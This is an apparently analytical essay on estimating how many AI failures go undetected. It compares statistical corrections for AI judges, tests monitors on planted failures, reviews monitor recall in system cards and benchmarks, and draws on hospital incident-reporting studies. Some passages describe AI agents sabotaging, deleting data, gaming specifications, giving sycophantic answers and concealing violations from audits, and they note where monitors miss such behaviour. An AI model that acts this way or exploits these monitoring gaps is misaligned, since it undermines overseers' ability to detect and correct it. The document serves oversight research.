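Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, corrects an AI judge's estimate of the failure rate without estimating q or f. The judge labels a large sample and a small random one, and people label the small one too. The difference between their failure rates in the small sample is then used to correct the judge's rate in the large one. Suppose the judge marks 12% of 100,000 conversations as failures. In a further random 1,000, it marks 125 as failures. People confirm 75 of these and find 15 more among the 875 it passed, for a total of 90, or 9%. The judge's rate of 12.5% in the small sample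 is therefore 3.5 points too high, and subtracting this from 12% gives 8.5%.

A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and moves it by a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's rates in the two samples:

θ̂ = 9% + λ × (12% − 12.5%).

Setting λ to 1 gives the untuned estimate, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. When the large sample is much bigger than the small one, the best λ is roughly the failure rate among marked conversations minus the rate among passed ones. Here that is 60% minus 1.7%, or 0.58, which gives an estimate of 8.7%.

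| Method | Estimated failure rate | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human labels alone | 9.0% | 0.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 8.4% | 1.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8.5% | 0.8 |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 8.7% | 0.7 |

The tuned estimate almost exactly matches the one from Swensen's double-sampling estimator: 12% × 60% + 88% × 1.7% = 8.7%. Prediction-powered inference with yes-or-no labels is thus a form of double sampling, and the AI labels reduce the human reading only by the fraction K, just as flags do.

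### How the corrections perform with AI judges

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI answers. They used 414 to 494 votes for each of three pairs of models and had two AI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, predict the votes. They used a random 10% of the votes as the human labels and repeated the split 1,000 times. All intervals were meant to contain the true win rate 90% of the time.

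Intervals based on the judges' uncorrected rates almost always contained the true value for some pairs and never did for others. PPI++ intervals contained it close to 90% of the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, while those from untuned prediction-powered inference were 0.35 to 0.44 wide. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true value, but they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide and so were of almost no use for telling who was winning. Chen and colleagues also proved that in large samples the Rogan-Gladen correction has a higher variance than untuned prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect.

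Even in the best of these intervals, the judges added little or nothing to the human votes. By the usual formula, the 40 to 50 votes in each split would alone give a 90% interval about 0.25 wide. The judges were too weak to improve much on that, recognising 64% to 82% of the first model's wins and 44% to 74% of its losses.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), Lee, Zeng and colleagues view the Rogan-Gladen correction more favourably. They also used Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, six target models and 100 random splits. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time and were 0.18 to 0.27 wide. These widths aren't directly comparable with Chen and colleagues' because the models, votes and judges differed.

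Lee and colleagues worked out when it is better to use human labels to correct an AI judge's estimate of the failure rate than to estimate the rate directly from those labels. Their formula gives the minimum accuracy for a judge that labels unlimited data and is equally accurate on failures and other answers. This minimum is 85% when half the answers are failures, about 93% when one in ten is, and about 99.99% when one in 10,000 is. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

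The Rogan-Gladen correction does better than prediction-powered inference when the failure rate changes but the judge's error rates do not. Suppose the true failure rate in the example with 1,000 human labels doubles from 9% to 18% the following month. The judge would mark about 19.5% of conversations. With the old human labels, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives 18%, untuned prediction-powered inference gives 16%, and PPI++ with the old λ gives 13%. The last two are too low because they assume that relationships which depend on the failure rate have stayed the same. In simulations, Lee and colleagues also found that only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased when the human-labelled data had a different share of correct answers. A company can avoid the problem by collecting new human labels each month.

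### Using one calibration for two models

A company can measure a judge's q and f once and reuse them in the Rogan-Gladen correction for every model it deploys only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of those models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when those rates differ between models.

Let J be q − f, which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If we correct model B's rate with error rates measured on model A, the estimate will be off by

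[θ_B(J_B − J_A) + (f_B − f_A)]/J_A.

A weak judge has a small J_A, which magnifies any difference between the models. When failures are rare, the first term is close to zero, and most of the error comes from the false positive rates. If f is only 1 in 10,000 higher for model B and J_A is 0.7, the estimate will be too high by 14 per 100,000, which is more than the failure rate in the running example.

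Fiedler tested this on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers. He used AI judges to compare the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judges made different errors on each model. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Math | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
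| Judge's uncorrected scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was actually ahead, but the shared correction put it far behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, so checking the error rates would have given a clear warning. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. In math, the shared correction also wrongly put Gemma behind, even though the interval for the difference in J included zero.

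Fiedler therefore thinks two models can share a calibration only if the interval for the difference in J includes zero, and even that is not enough. J should also be high for both models, and the gap between the models should be large enough that a small remaining bias could not reverse it. Checking this takes human labels from both models, which uses up part of the saving. Once the judge's error rates have proved stable across a group of models, the company can reuse them in later comparisons of those models.

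### How long an estimate of s lasts

A company that divides this quarter's reported rate by last quarter's detection probability, s, is also sharing a calibration. Any change in the system, its users or the reporting channels can make the old value of s wrong.

The mix of failure types can change s even when the channels catch each type at the same rate as before. Suppose the 1,000 failures in the running example consist of 250 rude replies, of which the channels catch 160, and 750 invented facts, of which they catch 40. A new model version then halves the number of rude replies and doesn't change the number of invented facts. Reports fall from 200 to 120. With the old s of 20%, the company would estimate 600 failures, a drop of 40%. The true number is 875, a drop of 12.5%, and s has fallen to about 14%.

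Differences this large between failure types are plausible. Dong also tested reports on scientific results, some with planted errors. Fixed rules flagged all 49 reports whose numbers did not match their own records, but none of the 25 whose numbers were wrong in the same way throughout. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25.

Changing a monitor's instructions can matter as much as changing its model. When Dong added one sentence telling the auditor to find what the visible tests did not cover, the number of defective programs it flagged in a single reading rose from 10 to 25 out of 56. The company should therefore treat a monitor as new whenever its prompt changes.

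The rate at which users report failures may change for reasons unrelated to the system. A business customer's staff may report failures that casual users ignore, and news coverage of a failure may prompt people to report similar ones for a few weeks. A review during those weeks would measure an unusually high s. In the theoretical model in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026), auditing itself changes agents' behaviour. Agents that it doesn't deter conceal their violations more, so the share of violations it catches can fall.

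Severity probably matters too, since users have more reason to report a failure that harmed them. But a random review can rarely establish s for severe failures alone. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 failures are severe and the channels catch 30 of them. Reviewers who read 100,000 unflagged interactions would find, on average, 0.2 of the other 20. If they find none, they can conclude from the rule of three only that the channels catch at least 9% of severe failures.

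### Dividing and repeating the review

If the company estimates s separately for each type of failure, a change in the mix causes less error. In the example with rude replies and invented facts, dividing the new reports by 64% and 5.3% gives the correct totals of 125 and 750 failures. In practice, both percentages would be uncertain, because the eight missed failures that reviewers find would typically include only one rude reply.

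Reviewers can sample by language, kind of customer or model version, which the logs record, but not by failure type, which they learn only by reading. Estimating μ in each of five equally risky groups as precisely as for the whole takes five times as many reviews, so most companies will have to choose the one or two groupings across which they most expect s to differ.

If the company replaces a monitor but not the AI system, reviewers don't have to read new interactions. The company can run the new monitor on interactions that reviewers have already labelled, provided that its engineers did not use those interactions to build the monitor. If the AI system changes, reviewers have to read new interactions, because the old ones can't show how the new version fails.

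Spreading the 100,000 reviews over the quarter, at about 1,100 a day, is better than doing them all in one week because the sample then covers every model version and any burst of publicity in proportion to traffic, as Pinterest's daily samples do. But the results for a single month will be very imprecise, and even a comparison of two full quarters reveals only large changes. Each quarter's log odds of detection have a standard error of 0.36, so the difference between two quarters has a standard error of 0.51. Starting from 20%, the estimate of s would have to rise to about 40% or fall to about 8% before the company could be 95% confident that detection had changed.

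## Tests with planted or already known failures

In the running example, reviewers read 100,000 interactions to find eight missed failures. A company can avoid that search by testing its monitors on failures it already knows about and counting how many they flag.

In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed planting bugs in software to estimate how many original ones testers miss. He called this error seeding. Before testing starts, someone inserts a known number of bugs into a program. Suppose they insert 25, and the testers, who can't tell which bugs are planted, find 20 of those and 40 original ones. The testers caught 80% of the planted bugs. If they also caught 80% of the original ones, the program started with about 50 original bugs, and about ten are still undiscovered.

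Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. Threat image projection software adds a stored picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. The mammography experiment described earlier used the same method.

### Estimating s from planted failures

If a company plants g failures and its channels catch h of them, the estimated detection probability is

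ŝ = h/g,

and the estimated number of real failures is y × g/h, where y is the number of confirmed reports. In the running example, suppose the company plants 100 failures and the channels catch 20. Then ŝ is 20%, and the 200 confirmed reports imply 1,000 failures. The 95% interval for s runs from 13% to 29%, which is narrower than the 11% to 34% that took 100,000 reviews.

The method assumes that the channels are as likely to catch a planted failure as a real one. If they catch 80% of planted failures but only 20% of real ones, the company will estimate 250 failures when there were actually 1,000. Planting more failures of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

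Planted failures will often be easier to catch than real ones. The person who invents a failure knows what is wrong with it, and the engineers who wrote the monitor's instructions probably thought of the same problem. Some real failures look fine on inspection, like the invented court cases in the New York attorney's brief.

The mix of planted failures also affects the estimate. In the earlier example, the channels catch 64% of rude replies and 5.3% of invented facts. If the company plants 50 of each, the channels will catch about 35% of them, and the company will estimate about 580 failures instead of 1,000, even though each planted failure was as hard to notice as a real one of its type. Estimating each type separately, as before, corrects this only for types that the company planted and the channels catch at least occasionally.

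A test that runs the monitor on stored transcripts also leaves out the later steps toward a confirmed report. If the monitor flags 98% of failures but staff wrongly dismiss a fifth of those flags, the company confirms about 78% of failures. To test the whole route, the company has to send planted failures through the live queue without telling the staff, then remove them from the count. It can't test user complaints this way, because no user had the planted conversation. Complaints may catch some of what the monitor misses, so s for all the channels together can be higher than the monitor's recall.

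Planted failures are useful for comparing two versions of a monitor. With 200 of them, a company could detect a rise in recall from 20% to about 28%. With 100,000 random reviews in each of two quarters, it could detect a rise only if recall reached about 40%. The comparison between versions is fair only if the engineers have not tuned either one on the planted failures.

### How OpenAI tested its coding monitor

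OpenAI uses an AI monitor to read the transcripts of the coding agents its employees use and rate misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the monitor's recall on several sets of known failures. When OpenAI ran these tests, people mainly reviewed transcripts rated 3 or 4.

| Known failures | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Staged sabotage, OAI-repo-sabotage test set | 100% |
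| Staged sabotage, BashArena test set | 99.1% |
| 21 real internal transcripts that OpenAI labelled severity 3 | 97.6% rated 3 or higher |
| 63 transcripts that OpenAI labelled borderline severity 3 | 69% rated 3 or higher, 98.2% rated 2 or higher |

The monitor did almost as well on clear real cases as on staged ones, but much worse on borderline cases. About 76% of clear and borderline cases combined would have reached the threshold for human review if the two kinds occurred in the same proportions as in these sets. Whether the borderline cases should count as failures depends on the written definition.

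OpenAI had the monitor classify each of the 21 transcripts ten times, so the 97.6% is an average that corresponds to 205 of 210 classifications. The five misses could all be on one transcript or spread across as many as five. The repeats measure how consistently the monitor rates those 21 transcripts but add no information about any others.

The uncertainty therefore depends on 21 cases. Even if the monitor had caught all 21 every time, the 95% lower bound on its recall would be only about 87%, because a monitor with 87% recall would catch all of 21 randomly chosen failures about 5% of the time. Treating the 210 classifications as independent would give a lower bound of about 95%, which is far too high.

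### Where the 21 transcripts came from

Even the 87% bound assumes that the 21 transcripts are a random sample of severity 3 failures. OpenAI does not explain in the card how it found them, but it seems unlikely to have read transcripts at random. In a simulation of internal traffic described in the same card, the monitor rated only 0.01% of the agents' turns as severity 3. At that rate, reviewers would have had to read about 210,000 transcripts to find 21. Since people mainly reviewed what the monitor had already rated 3 or 4, at least some of the 21 probably came from the monitor's alerts.

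If so, the test overstates recall. Let p be the chance that the monitor flags a particular failure in one reading. Some failures are easier than others, so p varies, and the monitor's recall is the average of p over all failures. But a failure with a high p is more likely to end up among the caught cases. If we run the monitor again on those cases, the share it flags will on average be

mean(p²)/mean(p) = recall + variance(p)/recall.

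This score equals the monitor's recall only if every failure is equally easy to catch. Suppose the monitor flags a fifth of failures with 97.6% probability and never flags the rest. Its recall would be 19.5%, but it would score 97.6% when retested on failures it had already caught. So if all 21 transcripts came from the monitor's alerts, its true recall could be anything from just above zero to 97.6%. The bias would be smaller if OpenAI had found some of the transcripts in other ways, or with an earlier monitor that made different mistakes.

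A fairer test would use failures found without the monitor. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This test avoids the circularity, but employees can report only what they notice, and those failures are probably also easier for a monitor to detect. The best test set would combine missed failures from a random review with caught failures in the right proportion, but a company that has enough of these has already estimated s.

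Recall on planted or previously caught failures is best treated as a rough upper limit on the monitor's recall in use, so a low score is more informative than a high one. A monitor that gives only 69% of recognised borderline cases a high enough rating is unlikely to do better on borderline cases that nobody has recognised. If a test deliberately uses unusually hard cases, however, the monitor may do better on real traffic.

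### Test results go out of date

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published three months later, defines severity 3 as misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI cautions that the severity levels are similar to those in earlier cards but not directly comparable, so the 97.6% can't be applied directly to the new scale. By September, OpenAI had also increased the number of misalignment categories it tracks from six to 11, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

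OpenAI reserves severity 4 for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. Its monitor has given this rating only in synthetic tests and as a false positive. The synthetic tests are therefore the only direct evidence of how well the monitor would detect the most serious failures, and nobody can yet check whether real failures would resemble the synthetic ones.

Recall can also change because the monitored system has changed. In the GPT-5.6 tests, OpenAI had the same AI monitor read the private reasoning of different models. The monitor's recall for destructive actions rose because GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the new models, described planned deletions more explicitly than its predecessor had. Its recall for false promises to keep working in the background seemed to fall, but Sol made so few of these promises that each result rested on only two to five cases, which were also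 unusually hard to spot. OpenAI calls the apparent decline highly uncertain. Tests that rely on misbehavior occurring naturally will have fewer cases to measure as systems improve.

GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models, and OpenAI reports that monitors are substantially worse at detecting misbehaviour from it. Recall measured on older models' transcripts may therefore overestimate recall on Astra's transcripts. OpenAI's production monitor also sees the agent's actions, so its recall may not have fallen as much.

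### Miss rates by type of failure

A single recall figure can hide large differences between types of failure. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 AI models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses. Each pair contains a failure and a sound response to the same task. The failures fall into three categories:

- Safety and permission violations are mostly harmful answers and insecure code.
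- In the sycophancy and bias cases, a model that had answered a question correctly switched to a wrong answer after the prompt suggested it.
- In specification gaming, a model exploits a loophole to appear successful without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that only passes the tests.

The table shows the share of failures that each of four monitors missed when limited to a yes-or-no verdict. The last column shows the share of sound responses that each wrongly flagged as failures.

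| Monitor | Safety and permission violations | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming | False alarms, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% | 33% | 10% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 24% | 21% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% | 49% | 38% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 29% | 18% | 32% |

Three of the monitors did best on safety violations and worst on sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini did worst on safety violations, so a company can't assume that its monitor misses the same kinds of failures as another company's. DeepSeek-V3's overall miss rate was 17%, but that figure depends on the benchmark's mix of failures. In a deployment where most failures were sycophantic answers, its miss rate would be closer to 33%.

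The results also depended on the monitors' instructions. When Yang and colleagues told the monitors to quote evidence for each failure they reported, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 7% of failures instead of 15%, but its false alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%. A recall figure means little without the false alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged everything would have perfect recall.

These false alarm rates probably would not apply to ordinary traffic, because most of it is less provocative than the benchmark's tasks. Some of the flags counted as false alarms may have been correct, because the benchmark's labels for harmful requests come from people's choices between two responses, and the response they preferred could still have been harmful. The four monitors in the table are inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, so their miss rates are a poor guide to those of the best current models.

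Yang and colleagues produced the specification gaming cases by adding misleading cues to existing tasks, such as an offer of a bonus for finishing that day. They did this because it is often impossible to tell whether a bad answer in ordinary use was gaming or incompetence. The resulting cases have clearer labels but are less natural, and the cue itself may alert a monitor that something is wrong.

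### Failures that nobody has described

A company can plant only the kinds of failure it has thought of. To estimate how its monitor would handle an unfamiliar kind, OpenAI took cases that people had already labelled, removed each case's category completely or almost completely from the monitor's instructions, and ran the monitor again. The monitor still gave a 3 to fewer than half of the severity 3 cases, but it gave 95% of them at least a 2.

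People mainly reviewed transcripts rated 3 or 4, so more than half of these cases would probably have gone unread. The monitor performed this badly even though one of its categories is meant to catch misalignment that the others don't cover. OpenAI was developing further stages to pick out unusual cases among those rated 1 or 2. Reading all of them would be a lot of work for people. In a later simulation of 54,218 coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's monitor rated 34 at severity 3 or higher and about 7,400 at severity 1 or 2.

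Recall may be even lower for kinds of failure that nobody has discovered. Every category OpenAI removed from the instructions was already known, in some cases perhaps because the monitor had flagged examples. Undiscovered kinds are probably harder to notice, or less like the categories still in the instructions.

Training a monitor on known failures can make it worse at finding others. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to recognise insecure code and similar safety violations in programming tasks. Its miss rate on that category fell from 14.8% to 0.3%, and its false alarm rate fell from 39.5% to 2.9%. But its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose from 43% to 90%. A company that tested the monitor only by planting insecure code would have concluded that it was almost perfect. When the model was trained on all of the benchmark's training data, which was much broader,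 it still missed 78% of specification gaming in code.

Dividing the number of reports of each type by its recall can't correct for a kind of failure that nobody has described. There are no planted cases of it, and if the channels never catch it, there are no reports to divide. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 failures in the running example are of this kind. Even with perfect estimates of recall for every other type, the company would estimate a total of 700. A random review of 100,000 unflagged interactions would include about three of the 300, and reviewers could recognise them as long as the written definition of a failure covers what the system did.

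## What validation studies found in hospitals, on roads and in document review

Hospitals have reporting systems much like those of AI companies. Staff file a report when they notice that medical care has harmed a patient, and managers use the reports to decide what to fix. Several research teams have tested these systems by having nurses and doctors look for such injuries in randomly chosen medical records, then checking whether staff had reported each one.

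In the running example, a random sample of all traffic was a poor way to estimate the detection probability, s, because 100,000 interactions contained only about ten failures. The same design works in hospitals because harm is common there.

### Medical records compared with staff reports

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a random sample of 780 patients from the million or so on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the records and passed 420 cases to physicians, who found 302 instances of harm. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) then asked each hospital whether its reporting system contained the event. Hospitals answered for 293 events and had captured 40 of them, so s is 13.7% (95% interval 10.0% to 18.4%).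 The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the request came two years after the events and some hospitals may have lost or withheld reports.

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) found a much lower reporting rate at three large US hospitals with well-established safety programmes. Reviewers searched the records of 795 randomly sampled adult patients for "triggers", such as a dose of an antidote, that suggest something went wrong. Physicians then decided whether care had harmed the patient. Together, the record review, an automated scan of billing codes and staff reports identified 393 adverse events. Staff had reported four of them, or 1.0% (exact interval 0.3% to 2.6%).

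The counts for the three methods (354, 35 and 4) add up to exactly 393, so either no two methods found the same event or the paper counts each event under only one method. If the methods didn't overlap, the reviewers missed all four events that staff had reported, two of which left permanent injuries. If the paper counts each event under only one method, staff may have reported more than four.

A second check at one of the hospitals suggests that the reviewers missed little. A separate team read everything the hospital held on the same patients, including their earlier and later records. Of the patients this team found to have had an adverse event, the trigger review had identified 94.9%, the billing scan 5.8%, and staff reports none. A broader set of billing codes caught 46.6% but wrongly flagged about 10% of the other patients. The second team still could not find harm that nobody had written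 down. All ten authors had ties to the institute that developed the trigger review, and the institute paid for part of the study.

Patients can also report harm themselves. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, compared 5,375 records from 14 Dutch hospitals with staff reports, informal complaints, formal complaints and legal claims. The records contained 498 adverse events, of which 18 (3.6%, with an exact interval of about 2% to 6%) appeared in at least one of the four channels. This percentage may not hold for patients in general, because up to half of each hospital's sample were patients who had died there and the figure is not reweighted.

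Staff had reported ten of the 18 events and patients nine, with only one reported by both. (The paper also gives 14 for patients, but that seems to count their complaints and claims rather than events.) Adding complaints to staff reports therefore nearly doubled the number of events caught, although both channels performed very poorly. The events staff reported were, on average, more preventable than those patients reported.

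Other hospital studies have found similarly low rates. According to *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, a 2016 systematic review by Hibbert and colleagues concluded that voluntary reporting finds about 4% of the adverse events that a trigger-based review finds.

### What counts as a caught event

A company with 200 confirmed reports would estimate about 1,500 failures if it used the inspector general's detection probability and 20,000 if it used Classen and colleagues'. Some of this difference is probably real, but some comes from how the researchers defined harm and what they counted as a report of it.

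The Dutch study shows how much the second choice matters. Seventy of the 498 adverse events had happened to patients who were the subject of at least one report. Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues compared dates and descriptions, and found that most of the reports were about something else. If they had counted any report about the right patient, they would have put s at 14%. An AI company has to make the same comparison, because a user may complain about an assistant's tone in a conversation where it also invented a fact. If staff consider only the tone and close the complaint, the channel has missed the invented fact.

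HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, repeated the hospital study with patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals gave information on 266 harm events. They had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and the inspector general could not tell whether they had captured the other 16%. The detection probability was therefore between 35% and 51%, compared with 14% ten years earlier.

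The new study also counted events that hospitals caught through other kinds of surveillance, so its result does not mean that staff had become three times as likely to report harm. Hospitals had found 54% of the 94 events by reviewing medical records. An AI company would see a similar jump if it added a monitor and then compared its new s with an old one based on user reports.

Staff often fail to report harm because they do not think of it as something to report. In the 2012 study, hospital administrators gave this explanation for 62% of all events, and so for most of the unreported ones. For example, staff had seen no obvious error, or the event was a common side effect. None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews kept a list of the events that staff had to report. Another 25% of events went unreported even though staff usually report events of that kind. If staff had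 reported all of these, s would have risen only to 38%.

Detection also varied greatly between types of event. Staff reported all five falls that injured a patient, but none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much intravenous fluid. A fall is sudden and easy to recognise, and hospitals train staff to report it. But five reports out of five are consistent with a detection probability as low as 55%. Even clearly defined events can go unreported. In a September 2025 study listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page, nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that caused a major injury and put a resident in hospital.

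Hospitals don't always tell the authorities about the events they capture. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they captured in the newer study to an outside body, but they reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. If hospitals capture reportable events about as often as other events, only 12% to 17% of the events that should reach the authorities do. This estimate is rough because it depends on 15 cases. A regulator counting AI incidents would likewise miss those that companies failed to capture and those they captured but didn't report.

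### Whether channels catch serious events more often

The two American studies that reported counts by severity give little reason to expect that the channels in hospitals miss mostly minor events. If they did, low detection would matter less.

| | More serious events that staff reported | Less serious events that staff reported |
|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG, 2012 | 12.9% of 124 (8.3% to 19.6%) | 14.2% of 169 (9.4% to 20.8%) |
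| Classen and colleagues | 2 of 33 | 2 of 360 |

In the first row, the more serious events are mainly those that prolonged the hospital stay, caused permanent harm, required life-sustaining treatment or killed the patient. In the second row, an event that only prolonged the stay counts as less serious.

The inspector general found no significant difference between the two groups. Staff had reported only two of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The unreported events included the deaths of four patients who bled after receiving blood thinners. An exact interval for two out of 18 runs from 1% to 35%, so staff might still be twice as likely to report these events as the others.

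In the study by Classen and colleagues, staff reported 6% of the more serious events and 0.6% of the rest. These figures conflict with the study's conclusion that staff reports seemed no better at catching severe events, but four reports are too few to tell whether that conclusion is wrong.

In the Dutch study, the reported events were more severe on average than the unreported ones (5.3 compared with 4.5 on a seven-point scale). The difference was not statistically significant, but the test had only a 34% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The inspector general's newer study again found that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than events that caused temporary harm.

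Less severe road crashes are more likely to go unreported. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that about 60% of crashes that only damage property are not reported to the police, compared with about 32% of crashes that injure someone. Fatal crashes are almost always recorded.

The contrast probably arises because people at a crash can see how bad it is and need the police or an ambulance, while a fatal infection in a hospital can look like the natural course of an illness. AI failures probably include both kinds. A user will notice that something is wrong if an agent deletes their files, but may not notice if a plausible answer to a medical question is dangerous. A company therefore shouldn't assume that its reporting channels catch most of the serious failures unless those failures are easy to notice.

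### A screening study that interviewed both groups

The hospital studies sampled patients whether or not anyone had filed a report. Howard, Ryan and colleagues (2018) instead used the two-phase design in *Accuracy of the Whooley questions and the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale*. Midwives at a London maternity service asked 9,963 pregnant women two questions about low mood. Researchers then offered a long diagnostic interview to all eligible women who had answered yes to either question and to a random sample of those who had answered no to both.

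| Answer to the midwife | Women | Interviewed | Depressed | Estimated depressed women in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to either question | 906 | 287 | 130 | 410 |
| No to both | 9,057 | 258 | 17 | 597 |

The questions therefore identified 410 of about 1,007 depressed women, or 41%. Without the weights, the figure would have been 130 out of 147, or 88%, because of the verification bias described earlier. The approximate method used for the running example gives the 41% estimate a 95% interval of about 30% to 53%, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 17 missed cases.

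The researchers had planned to interview 400 women who answered yes and 200 who answered no. They assumed that the questions would catch 95% of depression. Under their assumptions, the 200 interviews would have found only about one missed case, far too few to measure how many the questions miss. They later changed the target to 300 in each group for an unrelated reason. Fewer women who had answered yes were joining than expected, while the target of 200 for the other group had already been met. The study found 17 missed cases mainly because the questions worked much worse than assumed. A company that assumes its monitors work well when deciding how many cases to review may likewise find too few missed failures to measure the miss rate if the assumption is right.

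The assumed sensitivity of 95% matched what a systematic review had found for the same questions in other settings. But as Howard and colleagues point out, earlier studies usually had a researcher hand out the questions in writing, whereas here midwives, usually without training in mental health, asked them aloud in a routine appointment. The women were also more diverse than in the earlier studies. A monitor's score on a test set could overstate its performance in deployment for similar reasons.

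Two weaknesses of the study are easier to avoid with AI logs. First, 62% of the eligible women who had answered yes and 71% of those who had answered no did not take part, so the women interviewed may have differed from the rest. Reviewing logged conversations doesn't require users to take part, although users may have opted out of having their data reviewed. Second, the researchers who agreed on each diagnosis could see how the woman had answered the midwife. This may have made them more likely to diagnose depression in women who had answered yes, which would make the questions seem more accurate than they were. An AI company can prevent this by hiding the flags from its reviewers.

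### Sampling the discarded documents

In large lawsuits, lawyers use software to find the relevant documents in a collection that may contain millions. They can check what the software missed with an elusion test, which counts the relevant documents in a random sample of those discarded. The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, and it corresponds closely to the missed rate, μ.

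Critics of the test object that a low elusion rate can hide poor recall when few documents are relevant. Suppose that 10,000 documents in a collection of one million are relevant, and a search retrieves 5,000 of them and nothing else. The elusion rate is only 0.5%, even though the search missed half of the relevant documents. A search that retrieved nothing would have an elusion rate of 1%. If 200,000 documents had been relevant and the search had retrieved half of them and nothing else, the elusion rate would have been 11%, making the problem obvious.

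The test can also find no relevant documents by chance. In the example, the search missed half of the relevant documents, but a sample of 299 discarded documents would still contain none of them 22% of the time. That is the sample size needed to show an elusion rate below 1%, and even a rate just under 1% would be consistent with a recall of only 33%.

Defenders of the test can answer that it is a final check that takes little work and was never meant to measure recall by itself. The objection also no longer applies once the lawyers combine the elusion rate with the number of relevant documents they retrieved, as the formula for s does with μ and ρ. But the sample then has to be large enough to estimate a very small rate, which takes more work.

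AI failures are an extreme case of the same problem. In the running example, 99.992% of unflagged interactions contain no failure, but the channels miss four failures out of five. A company that published only the first figure would be accurate but would badly mislead readers about its monitoring.

### Asking people what they did not report

When there are no records to review, researchers can ask people directly. US colleges must publish how many sexual assaults students report to them each year. The total rose by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018, while the number of students hardly changed. Researchers can't tell from these counts whether assaults became more common or students became more willing to report them.

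In *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, Bradshaw and Blei (2024) had no campus with complete data to compare reported counts with, so they set their model's priors using the National Crime Victimization Survey. The survey asks a large sample of Americans about crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the authorities. They applied the model to 1,973 colleges, and the results suggest that the overall reporting rate rose between 2014 and 2019 and varied widely between colleges. A college may therefore have more reports than its neighbour only because its students are more willing to come forward.

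The survey is a weak reference point because each year's sample contains few sexual assaults. Its estimate for people aged 18 to 20 was 1.2 per 1,000 in 2014 and 10.1 in 2018, and the government marks the first figure as unreliable. The survey also covers young people in general rather than students. Since nobody knows the true totals, Bradshaw and Blei could check only whether their model predicted reports that were not used to fit it, and a model with the wrong reporting rate could pass that test.

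A further weakness of surveying AI users is that a survey would miss failures they never noticed. If users noticed one failure in five and reported half of those, a survey would suggest a reporting rate of 50% when the true rate was 10%. It would still show what share of noticed failures users report, which would help in deciding whether to make the report button easier to find.

### Sample sizes that hospitals could afford

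*Estimating the Frequency of Inpatient Adverse Events* reported a median review time of 19 minutes per medical record with one tool and 29 minutes with another. At the slower pace, reviewing the records of the 780 patients in the inspector general's first study would take about 380 hours, and that sample contained around 250 events that the hospitals had missed. In the running example, 100,000 reviews at five minutes each would take about 8,300 hours and find eight missed failures.

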